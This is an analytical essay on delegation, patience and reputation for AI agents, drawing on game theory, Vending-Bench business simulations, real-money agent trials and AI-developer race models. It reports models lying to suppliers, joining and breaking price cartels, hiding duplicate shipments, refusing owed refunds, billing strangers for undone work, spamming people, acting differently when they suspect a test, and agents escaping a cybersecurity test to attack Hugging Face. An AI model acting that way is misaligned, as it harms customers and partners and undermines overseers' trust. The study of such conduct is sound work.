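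Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied this to companies whose owners hire managers. If companies compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than it adds to profit. Suppose the market price is 13 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two owners who run their own companies produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one of them hires a manager who will certainly produce 6, the other does best by cutting back to 3, and the profits become 18 and 9. But the second owner can hire such a manager too. When both choose their managers' incentives as well as they can, each company produces 4.8 and earns only about 11.5. (If the companies compete on price instead, owners do the reverse and reward managers less than fully for profit.)

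A patient delegate can help an impatient owner in the same way. Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine maker discounts at 25% a year, the pump supplier discounts at 10%, and each round of bargaining takes a week. Rubinstein's formula gives the owner 30% of the profit they are dividing. If the supplier believed it was bargaining with an agent that discounts at 10%, the owner would get 50%. The owner would get this larger share without waiting, since the theory predicts an immediate agreement.

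The supplier has the same incentive. An agent that acted as if the supplier's rate were 5% would push the coffee-machine maker back down to 34%. This looks like a slower version of the commitment race, in which each side tries to use the agent that can hold out longer. Liang and Xu changed only one side's prompt at a time, so they did not test this contest. Their closest test was the negotiations without discounting, where neither agent had a reason to hurry. The agents still agreed 98% of the time, which is mildly reassuring, although the limit of ten rounds probably helped.

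The owner gains from prompting the agent to be patient only if the supplier believes that the agent is patient. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that secret instructions cannot serve as a commitment if everybody knows that the principal can make the agent act just as the principal would. The supplier has to guess the instructions, and whatever it guesses, the owner does best with instructions that serve the owner's real interests. The supplier knows this, so it bargains as if it were dealing with the owner directly.

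Instructions that the owner can rewrite have a similar weakness, even if the supplier can read them. If the supplier refuses the agent's offer, further delay hurts the owner more than the instructions assume, so the owner would like to settle. A supplier who expects the owner to step in has no reason to concede, unless some institution prevents the owner from taking back control.

Katz also describes an exception. Real contracts contain terms meant for other purposes, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, and these can commit the agent as a side effect. A developer's training might commit a model in the same way. If training made the model slow to concede for reasons unrelated to any one deployer, and the deployer could not undo it, the supplier would have grounds to believe the agent was patient without seeing the prompt.

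Koçkesen and Ok (2002) argue in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that hiring an agent can help a player even when the agent's terms are secret. In their example, one player offers a split of either 5 to 1 in its own favour or 1 to 5, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts the worse offer, because 1 is better than nothing. If the responder can instead pay to hire an agent on secret terms, nobody would pay for an agent who accepts the worse offer. The proposer should therefore infer that a hired agent has orders to refuse it, and make the better offer.

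I find this convincing when a company goes to the trouble of hiring a famous litigator, but much less so when it uses an AI agent. Companies use AI agents to save staff time, so a supplier who meets one learns hardly anything about its instructions. The argument also assumes that the principal cannot renegotiate the agent's terms once the game has started, but a principal can edit the prompt in a minute.

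Liang and Xu avoided these problems by telling both agents both factors as facts. Their results therefore show how much prompted patience helps an agent when the other side fully believes in it. Patience may still help when nobody announces it, since an agent can demonstrate it by holding out. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But holding out takes time, and the delay hurts an owner who is really in a hurry.

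### Patience without instructions

Many deployers will write nothing about patience, so the agent will fall back on whatever it learned in training. There is still little evidence about what that default is. In the questionnaires described earlier, models' answers shifted with the context. The small Alibaba model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely was more consistent when the question set no deadline. In that case, it kept the same choice between sooner and later money even when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

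The same researchers also tried to change the model's patience by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, in the layers where it seemed to weigh short-term against long-term outcomes. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and the model's free-form writing shifted from dealing with emergencies to talking about strategy. A slightly stronger push degraded the text, and pushing in the opposite direction made the model more short-term. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. If the method works more widely, anyone who controls a model's internals could alter an agent's patience without changing its prompt, and a supplier who read the whole prompt still wouldn't know how patient the agent was.

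Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured a different default, the attitude to risk. They asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk, without telling them how to weigh the two. Every model avoided risk, but how strongly depended on which company had made it. The models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences could change when an option moved within the list or when the researchers added a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster also used fine-tuning, a further round of training, to give one open model a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target.

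These results do not measure patience. Still, if default patience behaves similarly, it would differ between developers, and deployers with fine-tuning access could change it. It would also be least reliable in close decisions, because a small change in the strength of a preference only alters the choice when the options are nearly equal. An agent that discounts the pump contract at close to the critical rate of 20% might keep the promise or cancel it depending on which option its prompt mentioned first.

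Prompts also pass on differences between the people who write them. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write negotiating instructions for the same model. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the results reflected the differences between these principals and even amplified them. Liang and Xu also cite a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. The strategy in the prompt was again a major influence. Delegating to the same software will therefore not make an impatient owner and a patient one behave alike. An owner might convey impatience without mentioning a discount factor, for instance by telling the agent to get the deal done.

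### Bargaining without a reputation

The bargaining study shows that a deployer can set an agent's patience, but it doesn't show that a patient agent will be honest. Its agents never met again, nobody else heard how they had behaved, and neither side could break a contract after agreeing to it. In this setting, patience is only the ability to hold out for a better price. A pump supplier worries instead about whether the agent will still honour the agreed price when a cheaper offer turns up.

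The patient agents may also have been less honest. Liang and Xu had a language model classify the tactics of buyers with high demand. These buyers posed as buyers with low demand in an average of 17.8% of their turns when both sides were patient, but only 9.2% when the buyer was impatient, although theory predicts more pretence in the second case. About 56% of all classified turns combined a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. Some of this is ordinary haggling, and another model's classification of an agent's motives is imperfect evidence. But the agents had no reason to be more honest, because they had no reputation to protect.

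Repeated games come closer to the supplier's problem, because the same players meet again and can punish each other. The chance of another round works like a discount factor. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs, betraying a partner brings 5 instead of 3 once, but if the partner never forgives, every later round brings 1 instead of 3. Cooperating therefore brings at least as much in total as betraying if the chance of another round is at least one half. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, reasoning models cooperated far more when the game had no stated end, which fits this logic.

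Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this game between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and well-known fixed strategies, varying the chance that each round would be the last. The models' explanations of their moves often mentioned the likely length of the game, but the models did not all act on it in the same way. Google's Gemini models adapted and exploited partners who cooperated too readily. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in harsh conditions where doing so hurt their results badly.

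A direct test of the pump promise would combine the two kinds of experiment. The agent would sign a contract and then receive a cheaper offer, and the experiment would vary whether other suppliers hear about a cancellation. If they do hear, the promise is worth keeping at a yearly discount factor of 5/6 or more, so an agent that follows its prompt should honour the contract at 0.9 and cancel at 0.7 or 0.4. If they don't, it should cancel at all three. An agent that kept its word in every case would be the safest for a supplier, because its owner could not make it break a promise just by lowering the discount factor in the prompt.

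## AI shopkeepers told to maximise money after one year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has had dozens of language models trade for a simulated year, which gives each model many chances to keep or break its word. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and answers refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

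A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can trade and make agreements, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Lukas Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the company, explained in the talk *Vending-Bench* that it first wanted to know whether a model could run a business coherently for a long time. Neither version began as a test of honesty. The company became interested in conduct after seeing how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, made its money.

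### A deadline set by the principal

The principal sets a hard horizon by telling the model that only its bank balance after one year matters and that "unrealized potential profits do not count". A dollar earned on day 300 counts as much as one earned on day 10, so the instructions imply no discounting within the year, but they give no weight to anything earned later. The model can't sell the business at the end, as a retiring owner could, so a good reputation is worth nothing to it on the last day.

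The deadline's effect on a refund decision should depend on how much a refusal costs in later sales. Suppose a customer wants $3.50 back and refusing would lose the machine 2 cents a day. The loss takes 175 days to reach $3.50, so a model that maximises only the final balance should pay in the first half of the year and refuse in the second. If refusing costs half a cent a day, the loss stays below $3.50 for the whole year, and the model should refuse from the start. An owner with no deadline who discounts at 10% a year would value even that smaller loss at about $18 and would pay the refund.

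The pump promise, which needs a horizon of at least five years, fails under these instructions even on the agent's first day.

### The July 2026 round

In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In September it tested three newer models. The table gives average final balances for the models with results in both versions. Arena figures can be compared only within a round, because the competitors changed from one round to the next.

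| Model | Round | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Some press reports mixed up the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents the $11,182 as the result of a year of competition and links it to broken agreements with rivals, but Opus 5 earned that sum in runs without rivals. It did break agreements in the Arena, where it finished slightly behind Sol, while Kimi K3 ended with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

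In the best-known betrayal, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account relayed by Reece (2026).

Undercutting by one cent can be very profitable because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose three sellers keep a truce at $2.15 and share the sales equally. Each earns an average of about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. A seller who undercuts the others by one cent earns 64 cents on every bottle until they respond. If they take a week to respond and a price war then permanently eliminates all profit, undercutting earns about the same as 21 more days of the truce. A model that maximises only its final balance should therefore keep the truce until about the last three weeks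 of the year.

Sol broke it at once, apparently early in the game. The deadline alone does not explain this, unless Sol expected its rivals to forgive the breach quickly. Sol may not have planned beyond the next few days.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Andon Labs' count as reported by TechFeed. After Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3, it did not mention this for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

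A truce like this, in which competitors agree on minimum prices, is an illegal cartel, and customers gain when it collapses. Breaking one is therefore not a good measure of whether a model would break an honest contract. Making an agreement only to exploit it is more worrying, and a pump supplier would want to know about that.

Refunds are a simpler test, since the customer has paid for something faulty. Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 5 did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved a refund. Andon Labs estimated that refusing refunds was worth at most about $424 a run, which is less than 4% of what Opus 5 earned alone and about 6% of what it earned in the Arena. A company could make its agent pay every refund at little cost, even if customers never rewarded the company for doing so.

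### The September 2026 round

The September models colluded less and lied often. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four Arena games among the three. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. Several solo runs included such lies. On day 6 of one, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but not got. The new supplier matched the false figure. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. xAI's Grok 4.7 told a supplier on day 303 that a competitor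 charged $2.45, when the competitor charged $2.55.

GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock after promising to withdraw it. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

In the Arena, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. But Opus 5.5 still refused customers' refunds, which suggests that honesty towards one group of partners is only weak evidence of honesty towards another.

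The lies were not necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, a larger OpenAI model that never lied, holds the solo record at $15,515. A capable negotiator can find cheap suppliers without inventing quotes, although Astra might have earned more by lying.

### One instruction, different conduct

An earlier comparison between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 provides the clearest evidence on whose aims govern an agent. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items under the same instructions. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented competing quotes, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers.

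Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone, $10,937 against $7,524, but GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson says GPT-5.5 won simply by offering lower prices.

Both models had the same principal, deadline and simulated customers. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between hundreds of refunds and none, so the difference must come from the models, and therefore largely from how their developers trained them. This is much stronger evidence that developers are a second source of an agent's aims than GPT-4o Mini's tendency to cooperate in games with a known end.

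GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, presumably including those who complained in the final days, when even a perfectly patient agent would gain nothing by paying. No discount rate would explain this. GPT-5.5 seems to have followed a rule that people who buy faulty goods get their money back. Such a rule protects customers better than an agent's patience does, because a deadline does not weaken it.

Models also differed when they met in the same games. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 made all the proposals to fix prices, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some, and GPT-5.5 accepted none, though it had joined cartels in earlier games. Five games is a small sample, but Fable 5 also formed cartels more often than Opus 4.8 in other Andon Labs simulations, in 9 of 12 runs compared with 4 of 12. This may partly be because Fable 5 sent its rivals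 about six times as many emails.

A developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next model will behave. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lied to suppliers. It found no deception by Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 lied to suppliers again. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol lied but GPT-6 Astra did not. A company that replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Sol could end up with an agent that deceives its suppliers without changing its instructions at all.

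Opus 4.8 offers a hint of how training might produce such changes. Petersson connected its poor earnings to Anthropic's disclosure that it had removed some training meant to develop business skills. The same change may also explain the better conduct, but nobody has isolated its effect. Opus 4.8 was also a worse shopkeeper in ways unrelated to honesty. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

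The reasons a model gives for behaving well may matter more as a deadline approaches. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it mostly seemed to do so because of the risk of being caught or punished. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". If these explanations reflect what drove the models, Opus 4.8 would have less reason to behave well on the last day, when little time is left for punishment, while Sonnet 4.5 would have the same reason as before.

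### Other explanations for the misconduct

Besides the deadline, the instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance could also encourage bad conduct, because some models may treat it as permission to deceive. People who play Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, similarly lie to one another during the game without being dishonest in the rest of their lives. The wording does not force a model to refuse refunds, as GPT-5.5's behaviour shows, but may still make refusals more common. The phrase and the one-year deadline appear in the same sentence, so comparing models under this prompt cannot separate their effects.

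Weak penalties probably explain the refused refunds better. Andon Labs' description of the simulation lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but not how earlier customers were treated. If refusing a refund loses no money later, even a model with no deadline has no financial reason to pay it.

Opus 4.6 seems to have reached a similar view. In a passage that Petersson showed, it had promised a customer called Bonnie $3.50 and debated whether to send it. It considered the risk of bad reviews and the time further emails would take, then turned to finding cheaper suppliers to grow the business. It did not mention the end of the year. According to Claude World, in its review at the end of a run it counted unpaid refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

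False names weaken the penalties further. The instructions for the solo test call the model Charles Paxton, and the models in the Arena also use human names. A rival can punish Charles Paxton for the rest of that run, but neither the name nor the record follows the model or its developer into the next one. The model is in a similar position to a seller who can open a new account after every season. The names don't explain why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 behaved differently, since neither had a lasting record to protect.

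Many models also suspect that they are in a simulation, and this can affect them in opposite ways. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it thought the simulation might punish collusion. In another run, Opus 4.8 noticed a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination probably did not count, and went ahead with it.

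The models' suspicion that they are in a simulation makes it hard to predict how they would treat real customers. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Days later, Andon Labs published its findings on the broken truces. Both results can be right if the model behaves differently in different tests. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business, so it is not safe to assume that they will drop the habits they show in simulations. This caution is justified because a model that mistakes a real customer for a simulated one could do real harm.

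### Agents with real customers

AI models have also misbehaved outside simulations, in two tests with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. None of them earned anything. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly.

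Andon Labs began a similar test with stricter rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over the 77-hour run. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

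| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable spent heavily on advertising and made almost all the sales. Its business selling same-day funeral programmes took in $338 and lost $503, the largest loss of the 15.

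The short scoring period favours this kind of caution. Advertising costs money immediately, while satisfied customers may return or recommend the business months later. A ranking by profit after 77 hours includes the whole cost and almost none of the later benefit, so it can put a model that built nothing ahead of one that found customers. It is uncertain whether Fable's businesses would ever have recovered their costs, since they turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people.

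The models still behaved differently. Faisal reports that Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. The rule on easy refunds also shows that a deployer who cares about refunds can require them, though with only 12 sales, the test can't show how reliably the models would have followed the rule.

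Andon Labs lets AI models run radio stations, a rare case of agents with an open-ended assignment. The station run by Opus 4.8 attracted the most listeners and sold an advertising slot for $250, but it spent its income almost immediately, partly on new songs. Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment and wondered whether training was to blame. One station is slight evidence, but it suggests that removing a deadline may not be enough to make an agent plan ahead.

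### Varying only the end date

If the deadline causes misconduct, we might expect more of it late in the year, just as eBay sellers receive more complaints shortly before they leave. The dated lies from the September round occurred on days 6, 200 and 303, so at least one came when almost the whole year remained. But Andon Labs chose these lies as illustrations, and three examples are too few to show whether lying became more frequent. Opus 4.8 kept notes with titles such as "endgame_plan", so it was aware of the deadline, but the titles don't show that it planned to treat anyone worse.

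Even a complete monthly record of refund refusals would not show whether the deadline caused them. If refusing a refund costs very little, a model that follows the deadline will refuse all year, and its record will look the same as that of a model trained to be stingy. Refusals could also rise near the end of the year for another reason, such as customers reporting more faults as a machine ages.

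A better experiment would change only the end date. Researchers could tell some copies of a model that its balance will be scored after three months, others that it will be scored after a year, and others that the business will continue indefinitely. They would stop every run without warning on day 80 and compare behaviour over those 80 days, much as Zhu and colleagues did with their cooperation games. They should also leave out "do whatever it takes", so that the wording does not hide the effect of the date.

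The test would need a penalty large enough for the deadline to matter. Suppose that in half the runs, refusing a $3.50 refund costs 2 cents a day in later sales, and the model is told this. With a three-month deadline, the loss is at most about $1.80, so a model that follows its instructions should refuse. With a one-year deadline, at least 285 days remain throughout the test and the loss is at least $5.70, so the model should pay. It should also pay if the business continues indefinitely. A model that pays in every version probably has a rule from its training, like GPT-5.5, and one that refuses in every version has a bad habit that a longer deadline will not fix. In the runs without a penalty, a model that only maximises money should refuse whatever the deadline.

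Twenty runs of each of the experiment's six versions would cost less than $3,000. A full year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in computing fees, so an 80-day run should cost about $23. For a few thousand dollars more, the researchers could repeat the experiment with another developer's model and add a version in which the final score includes what a buyer would pay for the business. If that version led a model to pay refunds until the last day, a deployer could keep the deadline and still give its agent a reason to protect the company's reputation.

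## Competition among AI developers and the time given to safety

The shopkeeping models had a deadline because their instructions set one. A company without a deadline may still act as if it had one when it expects a competitor to drive it out of business. AI developers could well be in that position. If so, competition shortens the planning horizon of the company that trains the agents, and perhaps also the time it spends checking that they are safe.

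### Displacement risk

Displacement risk is the yearly chance *q* that a competitor drives the principal out, so that its reputation stops paying. Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine maker discounts at 10% and sees a 15% chance each year of losing the business to a rival. As with the indebted company, the yearly loss of 1 from cancelling the pump contract counts only while the owner still has the business. If the rival cannot strike before the first loss falls, the losses are worth

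*L* / (*r* + *q*) = 1 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 4.

That is less than the 5 gained, so even this patient owner cancels. If the rival could act earlier, as the lenders could, the figure would be 3.4. The promise fails once the risk of displacement passes 10%, or 20% for an owner who does not discount at all.

So far the owner's choice has not affected the risk of displacement, but in a race, keeping a costly promise may increase it. Suppose the company earns 10 a year and its displacement risk is 5%. If the owner keeps the contract, the company is worth 10/0.15, or 66.7. Cancelling brings in 5 and leaves earnings of 9 a year, for a total of 65, so the owner keeps the contract. Now suppose that paying more for pumps than its rival permanently raises the company's risk to 6%. The company is then worth only 62.5 if the owner keeps the contract, so the owner cancels.

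This owner has a stronger reason to cancel when they are more patient. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raises the advantage of cancelling from 2.5 to 8.6, because an owner who cares about the distant future has more to lose if the company does not survive that long.

### Expecting a decisive lead

A developer might also stop caring about its reputation because it expects to win. If one company's AI got so far ahead that everyone had to accept its terms, that company would no longer need anyone's trust. Developers would then get no benefit from their reputations after the race ended, whether they won or lost.

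Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15% chance each year that the race ends, and a one-in-three chance that it will be the winner. Its displacement risk is then 10% a year. At that risk, a promise like the pump contract just breaks even for an owner who discounts at 10%. If winning would also make the developer's reputation worthless, the full 15% counts against the promise, and the promise's value falls to 4.

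With a long lead, a developer would act differently depending on which of the two motives it had. If it only feared displacement, it could relax and keep its promises. A developer that expected a decisive victory would have less reason to keep them, because it would be closer to no longer needing partners, but it would still want to avoid a disaster, which would hurt the winner too.

People in the industry discuss such an outcome. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman's description of the idea does not mean that OpenAI expects or plans for it.

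### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and skipping precautions helps a team to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

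Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost are equal at

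*s* = μ / (*en*),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The table gives the chance of a disaster at μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

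Information about capabilities raises the danger because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak skips precautions to have a chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it can maintain a safety level of only its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a close second forces it to take fewer precautions.

Adding rivals also usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to skimp on safety.

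The teams in this model cut safety even though none of them is impatient. The model covers a single race, with no business after it and no discount rate. So if a developer shortens its testing when rivals catch up, that does not prove its horizon is short.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the teams in their model, real teams have only vague information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time instead of jumping to an equilibrium. The model's assumption that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed seems more doubtful than these simplifications. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers will not pay for an agent that ignores their instructions. The model also has no customers or regulators, and its teams cannot make agreements, although the paper recommends that real teams consider doing so.

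The missing agreements matter most for the result about information. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Rivals cannot agree on a limit without some common measure of capability, so publishing information could reduce the danger in this case.

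The measure may not be good enough for setting a common limit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that comparing the two companies' scores is misleading because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that a cap on this score alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses rewards and may be more dangerous. For now, the developers know more about each other's progress but have no agreed limit, which is the more dangerous combination under the model's assumptions.

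### Permanent exit and customers who leave

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* studies a player who does not discount the future and deals with partners repeatedly, but whose actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. In the standard theory, a player this patient can build almost any reputation it likes, but in this game it may earn almost nothing, even when a good reputation would be extremely valuable.

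Even a patient player values future rewards less when it might be forced out of the game, and this could happen before it has convinced anybody. A company with a 15% chance of being displaced each year has a 38% chance of surviving the six years of poor returns it might need to convince a sceptical market.

Reputation works again under two conditions. First, the future must be valuable enough, after allowing for exit, to make good behaviour worthwhile, which is the same kind of comparison as in the pump example. Second, partners must treat the player the same way whenever they hold the same belief about it. Without the second condition, there are equilibria in which the player expects a later reward for revealing today that it is not committed, even though doing so will probably end the game. The paper calls these equilibria potentially pathological, and it is hard to imagine a developer's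 customers behaving that way, so the concern for a developer is the first condition.

Competition can also make a reputation more valuable. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) starts from a problem with monopolies. If a monopolist always works hard, its customers eventually become convinced that it is a good firm and blame any bad product on bad luck. The monopolist can then slack off without losing much, so it does, and customers can no longer rely on it to work hard.

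A firm with competitors cannot relax in this way, because customers compare it with the alternatives. In the equilibria Hörner concentrates on, customers leave a firm after a single bad experience. The longer a firm's record stays unbroken, the more it can charge, and firms work hard to protect that record. But bad luck also drives good firms out. If hard work succeeds 95% of the time and careless work 70%, a good firm has a 60% chance of surviving ten periods and a careless firm has a 3% chance.

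Firms can be displaced in both accounts, but careful firms are more likely to be displaced in a race, while careless ones are more likely to be displaced in Hörner's market. The company in the earlier example earns 10 a year and has a displacement risk of 5%. If cancelling the pump contract raised that risk to 15%, because customers heard about it and left, the owner would be left with 41 instead of 66.7. Patient owners would then have the most reason to keep their word.

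Which effect dominates for an AI developer depends on what its customers notice. A company whose purchasing agent loses orders will soon try another model. But the company cannot see how long the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, and it may lose nothing if an agent attacks somebody else's computers. Competition should therefore improve reliability more than it improves precautions against rare disasters.

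### Commitments that developers relaxed

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI had not published a promise to allow six months, so the change did not strictly break a commitment. Shorter tests are still likely to miss some dangerous abilities. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some of that model's had come to light only after two months.

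OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that month. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI looks for and what safeguards they require. The 2023 version tied the safeguards to the risk of OpenAI's own models. The new one added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar clause since 2024.

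The reasoning behind such a clause is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm once an equally dangerous model is available without them. That can be true, and even a patient developer could accept it. But the clause makes OpenAI's promise depend on its least careful competitor. If four rivals each have an independent 5% chance a year of releasing such a model, there is a 19% chance each year that OpenAI becomes free to relax its safeguards. People who rely on those safeguards therefore risk losing them even if OpenAI is perfectly patient.

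Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to hold back a model, and if necessary pause training, when the company's safeguards fell short of what the model's abilities required. Version 3 of the policy, released that month, dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued.

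Outsiders lost a clear line at which Anthropic had said it would stop. The risk reports partly make up for this by giving them something to check. Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company argues that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

Kaplan's reason could mean that a developer that stops alone may lose its business, which is displacement risk. It could also mean that stopping alone may leave the world no safer, because somebody else builds the same system a few months later. A developer with no fear for its own future could still find the second argument persuasive.

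### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 suggests the opposite. In July it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

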